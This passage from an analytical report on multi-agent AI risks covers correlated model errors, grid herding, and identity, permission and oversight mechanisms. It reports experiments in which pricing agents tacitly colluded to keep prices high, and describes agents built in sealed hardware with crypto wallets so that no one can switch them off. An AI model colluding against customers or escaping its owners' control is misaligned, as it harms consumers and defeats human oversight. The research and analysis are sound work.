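An employer gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.236 points, compared with 1.242 if they had used separate lists. Owners of agents may face a similar incentive, because each has a good reason to pick the most accurate model and none has to account for the resulting loss of diversity.

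The loss here is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the employers will have this effect, but they do not show that the effect is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

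### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several solves less of the problem than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, in which most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

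Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them. Part of the agreement comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

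*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked newer models to judge which of two responses was better, then compared each model's choices with reference answers. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

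| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The fourth column uses a standard formula for *n* judges with an average correlation ρ:

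```
equivalent number  =  n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

At a correlation of 0.2, even a very large panel of judges provides no more evidence than five independent judges would. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a vote will be.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The large models shared few errors with the small ones (a correlation of 0.07), so all eleven models together provided the most independent evidence. But their vote was less accurate than the three best models' vote. On a second dataset, about safety, the best models lost most of their advantage, and the vote of all eleven was the most accurate.

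Mistakes in the reference answers could exaggerate these correlations. A judge with 92% accuracy disagrees with the reference in only 8% of cases, and wherever the reference is wrong, good judges will all appear to make the same error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from four families gave the same answer, marked wrong, to 6 of 198 science questions, but two of those six answers were right and only formatted differently. Faulty references mattered less in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), though it tested smaller models. Removing suspect questions in that study changed the models' average error on each question by only 5.3%.

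Newer models therefore probably make more similar errors, though 0.56 may overstate the trend. The trend is also uneven, since on the safety dataset the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than the small models' errors.

### From answers to actions

In most of these tests, the model gives a single answer. An agent takes many steps and sees the results, so it may correct mistakes that a model answering once would not. But agents may also share tools and instructions, which can introduce more shared errors.

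The closest evidence comes from programming, because coding agents work in several steps and researchers can run the code they write. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 models, and ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

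Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using several programs still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This increase was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

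Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models fail together. They measured how well two models' responses compress as one file, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. After they corrected for how often each character appears, the most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure on ten other tests as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict correlated failure. An owner could use the method to choose a second model without knowing how either one works. However, Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, and they do not know whether adding these would make failures more or less alike. Agents that book, pay or negotiate could differ further from the models tested.

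### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed computers running Windows, but not those running macOS or Linux. A rule in the file tried to read a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them one by one.

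A faulty language model would probably be harder to notice than a crashed computer. The computer shows a blue screen, but an agent that swaps the day and month in dates still sends confirmations. The fault might also affect only some requests, so each agent's owner would see a few odd bookings and blame the customer.

Recovery would be easier because most agents reach their model on the developer's servers, so restoring the previous version there would fix them all without a visit to each machine. But this would not undo the wrong bookings and payments, and someone would first have to know that the model had changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one test of applying rules in March and 98.5% in April under the same model name. Chance may explain part of this rise, and the paper promotes a fixed rule engine as the alternative. But a fall of the same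 size could also reach every customer without a change in the model's name.

### The case for sharing

Shared components also have advantages. One supplier can correct a flaw for everyone at once. A component with many users also gets more testing than any one of them could do alone. Suppliers can reduce the danger of simultaneous failure by sending an update to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage.

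*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that several common objections to shared algorithms fail. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) One objection is that a candidate rejected by a shared algorithm will never find a job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so sharing changes who is left out but not how many. They add that bias may be easier to detect and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. They accept that diverse algorithms contain more information, but argue that a single shared system could combine them and do at least as well, if it were practical to build. Their argument concerns everyday hiring decisions and offers little reassurance about an outage, which could stop every clinic from taking bookings at once.

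In Kim and colleagues' simulations of hiring, employers' use of similar models had both harms and benefits. When 20 employers used a variety of models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. But when each employer had one vacancy, employers hired the strongest candidates by using the latest models, because the benefit of those models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their similarity. Applicants got jobs they liked better, on average, when every employer used the same model.

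### When diversity helps

Whether extra models make a system safer depends on how many have to fail before harm occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a 2% chance of fooling any one model.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | A tenth with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 2% |
| Three models read the records, and any one can leak them | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| A payment needs approval from two of three models | 0.12% | 0.30% |
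| A payment needs approval from all three models | 0.0008% | 0.20% |

When three models have access to the same patient records, any one of them could expose the records, and the chance that at least one does is slightly higher if they fail independently. Requiring several models to approve a payment reduces the danger, even when their failures share a common cause, but it also blocks more honest payments. If each model independently refuses 5% of honest payments by mistake, requiring all three to approve blocks 14%.

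The models also have to be comparably good for a majority vote to help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Unanimous agreement was much more reliable in *LLMs as a Jury*, where the four models were never all wrong on any of 530 mathematics problems. Their genuine shared errors in science came from common tendencies, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer should have been per gram.

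Checking different evidence can catch more errors than having different models check the same evidence. Three models reading the broken thermometer in Elm Clinic's therapy pool would all close the pool. A second thermometer would expose the fault even if one model read both.

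## Markets, collusion and unplanned coordination among agents

Connected agents can do harm even when each works correctly and nobody attacks them. They may all make the same sensible choice at the same moment, or discover that they earn more by not competing. Engineers therefore cannot remove such harm by repairing a component.

### 100,000 homes and one cheap hour

Suppose the heating agents in 100,000 homes can each move 3 kW of water heating to any hour of the night, and all choose 3 a.m. because it is slightly cheaper than any other hour:

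```
100,000 homes × 3 kW  =  300,000 kW  =  300 MW
```

The extra 300 MW of demand is roughly the output of a mid-sized gas-fired power station, and it appears within seconds. Supply and demand on a grid have to match continuously, so the operator needs the same amount of spare capacity, able to respond just as fast. A large national grid could probably cope, but the cables and transformers of one city might not.

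Raising the price of the crowded hour does not help if every agent reacts. Suppose the company charges more for whichever hour, 2 a.m. or 3 a.m., was busier the night before. The agents all move to 2 a.m., the company raises that price, and they all move back. The price signal arrives a day late and every agent responds to it fully, so the peak moves without shrinking. It does shrink if each agent in the dearer hour has only a one in ten chance of moving:

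| Night | Everyone moves: load at 3 a.m. / 2 a.m. | One in ten moves: load at 3 a.m. / 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW / 0 | 300 MW / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 300 MW | 270 MW / 30 MW |
| 3 | 300 MW / 0 | 243 MW / 57 MW |
| 5 | 300 MW / 0 | 197 MW / 103 MW |
| 7 | 300 MW / 0 | 159 MW / 141 MW |

After the seventh night, neither hour carries more than about 165 MW.

Random delays can spread the load within a single night. If each heater runs for an hour and its agent picks a random starting time within a four-hour window, only about a quarter of the heaters run at once. Demand then peaks at about 75 MW and takes an hour to build up. The delay has to differ from home to home, since the same 20-minute delay in every home would only move the peak to 3:20.

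Delays raise owners' bills slightly, because most homes then heat outside the cheapest hour. Any owner can save money by switching the delay off while everyone else keeps it, and nobody in a decentralised network can forbid this. The electricity company could get a similar effect by giving homes different cheap hours, so that agents heat at different times even when each is only trying to lower its owner's bill.

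### When buying leads to more buying

Each heater that switches on makes its hour less attractive, at least once prices catch up. Trading can have the opposite effect. In the smart-grid scenario of Darius and colleagues, automated traders buy and sell electricity and read the news for hints about prices:

1. An optimistic forecast leads several trading programs to buy, and the price rises slightly.
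2. Other programs, which follow price movements, notice the rise and buy too.
3. The trade press reports the rise.
4. The first programs read these reports as more good news and buy again.

The price stops reflecting the cost of generating power, and may collapse when a power station fails or some traders take their profits. Darius and colleagues argue that a short period of imitation by some mature trading programs could be enough to cause this, though they do not claim that such programs would follow each other indefinitely.

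They compare such a collapse to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

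The comparison is imperfect because a trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same futures market, and manipulation may have contributed to the crash. But the crash shows that simple systems can produce runaway feedback. The fund's program followed a fixed rule that anyone could have read in advance, and the danger came from how other programs changed the number it relied on. The crash also shows that a very short delay can help if it applies to everyone and interrupts the loop.

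### A reputation that nobody assigned

In Darius and colleagues' other scenario, which concerns social welfare, agents act for public authorities and citizens, evaluate those they deal with and share what they learn. An early misclassification can spread from agent to agent and become a norm that is hard to contest, and the result could be a social ranking that no authority designed.

A benefits office might send a man's appointment letter to his old address, and its agent then records that he missed the appointment. A second agent, which handles housing applications, reads this record and asks him for a larger deposit. He cannot pay it, and a third agent treats the failed application as further evidence that he is unreliable. Each agent has applied a reasonable rule to accurate records, and no official has made a decision that he could appeal against.

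The scenarios show that such harms are possible, but not how often they would occur. They also rely on simplifications, such as the herding scenario's assumption that the agents are of the same type. Experiments can measure how real models behave when they interact, although the researchers still choose the setting.

### A market with agents on both sides

In most online shopping with agents today, an agent visits a shop built for people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the shop has an agent too. Their simulated market, developed mainly at Microsoft, had up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask their agents about prices and amenities,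 compare offers and pay.

An order counted as suitable only if it met every requirement:

```
customer's benefit  =  value of the order (0 if anything is missing)  −  price paid
```

A suitable meal was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer. If the dish cost $10 on average, a suitable meal for $9 left the customer $11 better off, whereas an $8 meal without the live music left them $8 worse off.

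Interaction improved outcomes in this market. When the search returned the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total benefit. With a more realistic search, the leading companies' models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, without information about amenities. The agents got useful information by asking the businesses, which would have taken a person many phone calls.

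When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. If many customers' agents behaved this way, businesses would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

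Bansal and colleagues published these results in October 2025 and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so current agents may choose more carefully. But as long as such a bias exists, sellers and platforms can profit from exploiting it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on what it calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit shopping agents' biases. Consumers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

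### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also harm customers by competing less with each other. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this. Two agents, each setting the price for one firm, competed for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself but not send messages to the other. The agents were instructed to pursue long-term profit, with no mention of cooperation.

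Each unit cost 1 to make, and firm A's sales depended on both prices:

```
                         e^((2 − pA)/0.25)
sales of A = 100 × ─────────────────────────────────────────
                   e^((2 − pA)/0.25) + e^((2 − pB)/0.25) + 1
```

Here *pA* and *pB* are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits per period:

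| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A undercuts B | 1.65 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, A can gain 7.2 by undercutting B once. But if B retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, A loses 11.5 in each period of the price war. An agent that expects retaliation therefore has a good reason to keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with its rival.

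GPT-4 agents kept their prices high in an experiment that Fish and colleagues ran 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. The other emphasised profit instead, and the firms' profits came close to a monopolist's. Few owners would expect such a small difference in wording to have this effect.

The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this concern affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than in the original run, which is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than the notes alone.

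The problem has persisted with more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that emphasised profit, the average price was 1.79. Average profit was 27.2, a little less than halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

### Which differences between sellers bring prices down

Two identical agents are a poor model of a decentralised network, whose members have different owners, instructions and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these factors one at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit.

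| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
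| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of variety helped customers, as did having four or five sellers instead of two. Differences in model size didn't help, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A network could therefore contain many different models and still have inflated prices.

How an owner connects a pricing agent to the market may matter more than the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of setting up these agents, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Two firms sold the same product, and customers bought from whichever was cheaper. In one setup, the agent saw every past price, including its rival's, and chose a new price each period. Two such agents kept prices so high that consumers received 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other setup, the agent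 saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods. Consumers received 95% in this setup.

Bichler and colleagues changed parts of the setup one at a time in a market where the firms' products differed. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess in prices, but it made little difference whether the agent chose one price or a range of probabilities. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version was run only five times and the results varied widely between runs.

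Hiding information did less to lower prices when only one seller lacked it. An agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, because its fully informed rival kept returning to a high price. In the final third of that run, the market price averaged 0.26, compared with 0.356 when both agents could see prices. The ceiling was 0.36, and the competitive range ended at about 0.11. Two GPT-5.6 Terra agents also kept prices at or near the ceiling. Each of these mixed markets ran only once, as did a market of four Gemini agents that stayed at the ceiling from period 74 onwards. The four-agent result conflicts with the pattern Keppo and colleagues found, so having more sellers may not reliably prevent high prices.

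Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found automated repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace, which suggests that programs were already responding to each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations raised margins only if all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the finding that a different kind of competitor disrupts coordination, but that protection may disappear as more sellers adopt similar agents.

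### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents may have good reasons to coordinate. In Lucy's errand, the clinic's agent and the taxi firm's agent used "wheelchair-accessible transport" in different senses, and settling on one would have helped her. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents can do this without anyone in charge. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

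With all four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group eventually used the same letter. Groups running any model except Llama 2, the oldest, had a shared convention by the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference.

In tests with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without memories chose M 50.8% of the time, a difference from half that chance could explain. A preference emerged after two failed interactions. An agent that had tried M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. As M succeeded more often, more agents encountered it and repeated it. A developer who tested only agents without memories would have missed this bias.

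Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. The share needed in these models ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. An attacker might therefore need very few agents to change one convention and a majority to change another.

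*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a more recent test, found faster agreement, with six models reaching a convention within 50 interactions. For the five with detailed records, all of the first 20 interactions were matches, always on the first name in the list. The agents started with the same habit, much as different models often make the same mistakes, and had not worked out a convention together. This is a reason for caution about calling their agreement emergent. Ashery and colleagues had prevented this problem by shuffling the list for each agent. The newer test did confirm that minorities can be powerful, as six committed agents out of 24 replaced an established convention after 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent.

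*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports experiments with seven model families in which the stronger model's convention took over in groups that mixed different models. It attributes this to larger models asserting more strongly whatever most of their memories contain. If the same happens on the open web, the company with the strongest model could set conventions for agents it neither owns nor controls. This would be harmless for arbitrary letters, but for wheelchairs the agents might settle on "room for a folded wheelchair", and Lucy's mother would then have to wait for a much larger group to change its usage.

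### Why tests of single agents miss the harm

Detectability is probably the worst affected of the five dimensions of the risk profile. Suppose the clinics in Lucy's town would charge $50 for a session if they competed, but their agents keep the price 22% higher, at $61. Lucy has no reason to suspect anything, because every clinic charges about the same. An inspector who examined one clinic's agent would find an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. Bichler and colleagues argue that regulators need records of prices over time, because neither the prompt nor the average price shows how sellers arrived at that price. In a decentralised network, those records would be spread among many owners, most of whom have no duty to share them.

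The kinds of harm also change, because overpricing and herding require at least two participants. Severity depends on what the agents control. An overcharge costs each customer little, though the total can be large, but a sudden jump in electricity demand could damage equipment or cut off a city's power. Prices can fall again the next day, but few customers would recover what they overpaid. An established convention may persist until enough agents reject it together.

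The effect on likelihood is less clear. Tacit collusion was common in the experiments with two similar sellers, but several kinds of variety reduced it. The marketplace agents also helped customers find better deals by talking to businesses. No experiment has yet measured how these effects would balance out among thousands of independently owned agents with real money.

### Agent economies by accident or design

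Some of these harms depend on how closely agents' markets connect to the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) classifies such markets, which it also calls sandbox economies, by origin and boundary. A market can arise spontaneously or by design, and its boundary with the human economy can be permeable, so that money and effects pass through, or impermeable.

Suppose clinics' agents trade unused appointment times. The four combinations would give them very different markets:

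| | Permeable: agents trade in dollars | Impermeable: agents trade in credits that nobody can exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Quick to start and immediately useful, but a price spike reaches patients at once | Losses stay inside, but nobody has planned what happens when agents start to cheat |
| Designed | Rules can include random delays and trading pauses, but somebody must have the power to enforce them | The safest place to experiment, but success with credits may not predict behaviour with money |

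The main reason to design an impermeable market, according to Tomašev and colleagues, is to stop instability among agents from spreading quickly to the human economy. Such a market is less useful, because an agent that can spend only credits cannot pay for Lucy's taxi. Partial barriers are also possible. A market could let agents agree on trades freely but hold payments above a certain amount for an hour. The delay would give people time to notice a runaway price, but it would also slow down honest trades.

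Tomašev and colleagues expect a permeable economy to emerge by accident unless people act to prevent it. Changing how permeable it is would require many parties to act together, and each has a reason to wait for the others. For example, a clinic that held its agent's payments for an hour would make the market a little safer for everyone, but it might lose an appointment slot to another clinic that paid at once.

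## Identity, responsibility and the ability to stop an agent

Pete sells prints of his photographs and asks his personal agent to get pirated copies taken down from online shops. His agent hires a takedown agent for $20. The takedown agent sends Pete's pictures to an image-matching service, receives a list of 14 suspected copies and asks the shops to remove them. One of the 14 is a postcard by Nadia, who photographed the same bridge as Pete from the same spot. The marketplace where she sells it removes her listing automatically on Friday evening, and she loses $1,800 in sales before she notices on Monday.

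Nobody attacked these agents, and each one reported its task as completed.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pete | That his agent had hired another one | His own agent, before it sent the pictures |
| Takedown firm | Which listings were on the list | Any request it had not yet sent |
| Image-matching service | That Nadia's postcard was a weak match | Nothing, once it had delivered the list |
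| Marketplace | That Nadia had sold the postcard for years | The removal |
| Nadia | That somebody had complained | Nothing |

Nadia cannot sue an agent, because the law does not treat AI software as a legal person. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that liability usually falls on a system's developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers over a teenager's suicide to go ahead. That case concerned one company's product, whereas Nadia's involves four parties who can each blame the others. Pete never saw her listing, the takedown firm relied on the list, the matching service supplied only a score, and the marketplace acted on a request that looked valid. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it mainly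 compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, whereas Nadia lost sales.

A court could still settle this if the companies involved have addresses and keep records. But in an open network, the takedown agent might run on an anonymous person's computer or have hired another agent in another country. Nadia would then have no one to sue, and the marketplace could not ask anyone to stop the agent.

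### Systems outside the agent

Most safety research tries to improve the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that open networks also need "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which change road conditions for everyone, whereas driving lessons improve the individual driver. They say it can attribute actions to agents and people, shape interactions, and detect and repair harm.

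| Mechanism | What it can prevent | Who else has to adopt it | Cost to privacy or open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Harm for which nobody answers; one person posing as hundreds | Whoever verifies identities, and the sites that accept them | Less anonymity, and personal data that can leak |
| Signed requests | Impersonation of a known agent | Sites that check signatures | Sites may turn away unsigned newcomers |
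| Delegated permissions | An agent exceeding its task | Every service that receives a request | The issuer may learn where the agent goes |
| Logs | Disputes about who did what | Every company in the chain | Lasting records of what users did |
| Incident reports | Repeated harm that each victim sees only once | Victims, and a body that acts on reports | False reports against honest operators |
| Reversal | Lasting loss from a mistaken action | Whoever holds the money or data | Less certainty for honest sellers |

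The third column matters most in a decentralised network because nobody can order others to take part. Chan and colleagues point out that an identifier is useless until other parties recognise it, while a tool for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions helps its first user immediately.

### Tying an agent to a person

Identity binding means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only some authorities can look up the driver. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could similarly hold these identities. The marketplace would see that the removal request was linked to a verified person, and a court could obtain Pete's name.

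Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them.

An agent identifier distinguishes between agents that run on the same model. These agents may have different owners, memories and permissions, so a site may need to block one and admit another. An identifier could also connect an agent with the helpers it creates, which would expose someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. However, attackers could use identifiers to learn which websites a particular agent visits often, then plant prompt injections there.

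Signed requests let a website check an identifier. The signature works like the one on an A2A agent card, but it covers the address requested and the time, so a site can reject a copy of the request that arrives too late. A valid signature from Meta's agent Muse shows that a request came from Meta's software, but not which owner gave the instruction.

Sites may also want to know how an agent works, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. A certificate could provide this information reliably if the certifier checked it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because the worst sites had the most to gain from it.

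### Permissions that expire

Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that knowing who an agent is no longer suffices, and that others must be able to check what its owner authorised. Pete could give his agent a signed permission such as this one:

```
from:          Pete
to:            Pete's personal agent
may:           request removal of copies of photographs 1–40
may pass on:   once, with the same limits or tighter ones
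maximum:       20 requests
expires:       Friday, 18:00
```

Pete's agent would add a second signed permission for the takedown agent, perhaps limited to 12 photographs. A marketplace would check both signatures and check that the second permission was no broader than the first. If the takedown agent tried to change Pete's bank details, every service that followed the scheme would refuse.

Some limits are hard to enforce without a central party. If ten marketplaces each apply a limit of 20 requests separately, the takedown agent can send 200 in total. A shared counter would solve this, but whoever ran it would see where Pete's agent was active.

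Revoking a permission involves a similar choice. If a permission lasts an hour and nobody checks whether Pete has withdrawn it, an agent that sends one request per second, with no limit on the total, could send up to 3,600 more after he changes his mind. If services instead check with Pete's provider before accepting each request, revocation takes effect at once, but the provider can track the agent, and an outage at the provider also stops honest agents.

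None of this would have saved Nadia's listing, because the mistaken request was within the limits Pete had set. Permissions restrict what an agent may do, but they don't prevent it from making mistakes within those limits.

### Ways to interrupt an agent

An oversight layer monitors an agent and pauses it when an action looks risky, so that a person or another program can approve or reject the action. It might have shown Pete the weak match before the takedown agent sent anything. But frequent warnings lose their effect, and people tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Chan and colleagues also doubt that companies will offer as much control as users need, since a company that earns money from purchases has little reason to help users limit them.

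The approval could come from a party other than the owner. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a decentralised auditing network that agents would have to consult before sensitive operations, such as deleting files or transferring money. This would avoid relying on a single overseer, but if most of the auditors ran similar models, they might all approve the same mistake.

If agents reach a website through a separate channel, the website can also stop them without knowing who owns them. During a worm outbreak, it could close that channel and keep serving people. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this idea was time-sensitive, because agents would soon be able to use interfaces made for people and would have less need for their own. That has largely happened, so websites would have to make the separate channel faster or more reliable to attract agents.

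### Records, reports and reversals

Logs would help Nadia only if she could connect them. The takedown firm logged the request, the matching service logged the score, and Pete's agent recorded the original instruction. An investigator can reconstruct what happened if all three use the same transaction number, but has to guess if they don't or if one company deletes its log after a week. These records would also reveal a good deal about Pete's business to anyone who stole them.

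Pooled incident reports can reveal patterns that no single party sees. If the takedown agent makes the same mistake with 300 sellers on 40 marketplaces, each seller sees one removal and each marketplace sees seven or eight. Chan and colleagues would let agents file reports too, since a company that runs one agent usually cannot observe how that agent's messages affect another. Reports from those who deal with an agent may also be the only way to monitor it if it runs on its owner's computer. But agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, and attackers could use these to distract investigators. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, might encourage companies to admit failures.

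The marketplace could restore Nadia's listing in seconds, but this would not bring back the customers she lost over the weekend. Chan and colleagues suggest compensation for harm that nobody can undo. For instance, the takedown firm might deposit $2,000 with a third party before sending any requests, to pay sellers with valid complaints. Software could release the money automatically, but someone would still have to decide whether two photographs of a bridge are the same picture.

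When an agent's actions are easy to reverse, users who know that others will fix its mistakes have less reason to supervise it, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users insurance premiums or making them pay part of the cost of reversal. Merchants may also resist easy reversal, because they cannot plan their stock if agents' owners cancel orders unpredictably.

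### Agents that hold their own money

All these remedies assume that someone can answer for the agent or switch it off. Some developers are trying to build agents that no one can answer for or switch off. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) studied this movement through ten recorded talks and 13 interviews, mostly with developers and founders.

Such an agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the wallet's private key controls the funds, and no bank is involved. To keep people from getting the key, developers run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. The processor can also prove which program is running there. An investor can check that it matches the program the developer published, then send money to the wallet knowing that the developer has not secretly replaced the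 code.

The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024. It posted on Twitter and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans created a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion in total. Hu and colleagues describe the chatbot as managing its own wallet, but also report that Ayrey considered creating a charitable trust to hold its assets, with trustees to guide it.

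Other supposedly independent agents also rely on people and companies. One interviewee pointed out that the models do not run on the blockchain and that the agents act on centralised platforms. Another had built an agent whose email and Twitter accounts he could not open. Yet he also described a system of keys that could let one person, several people or a vote authorise updates, and so change the agent.

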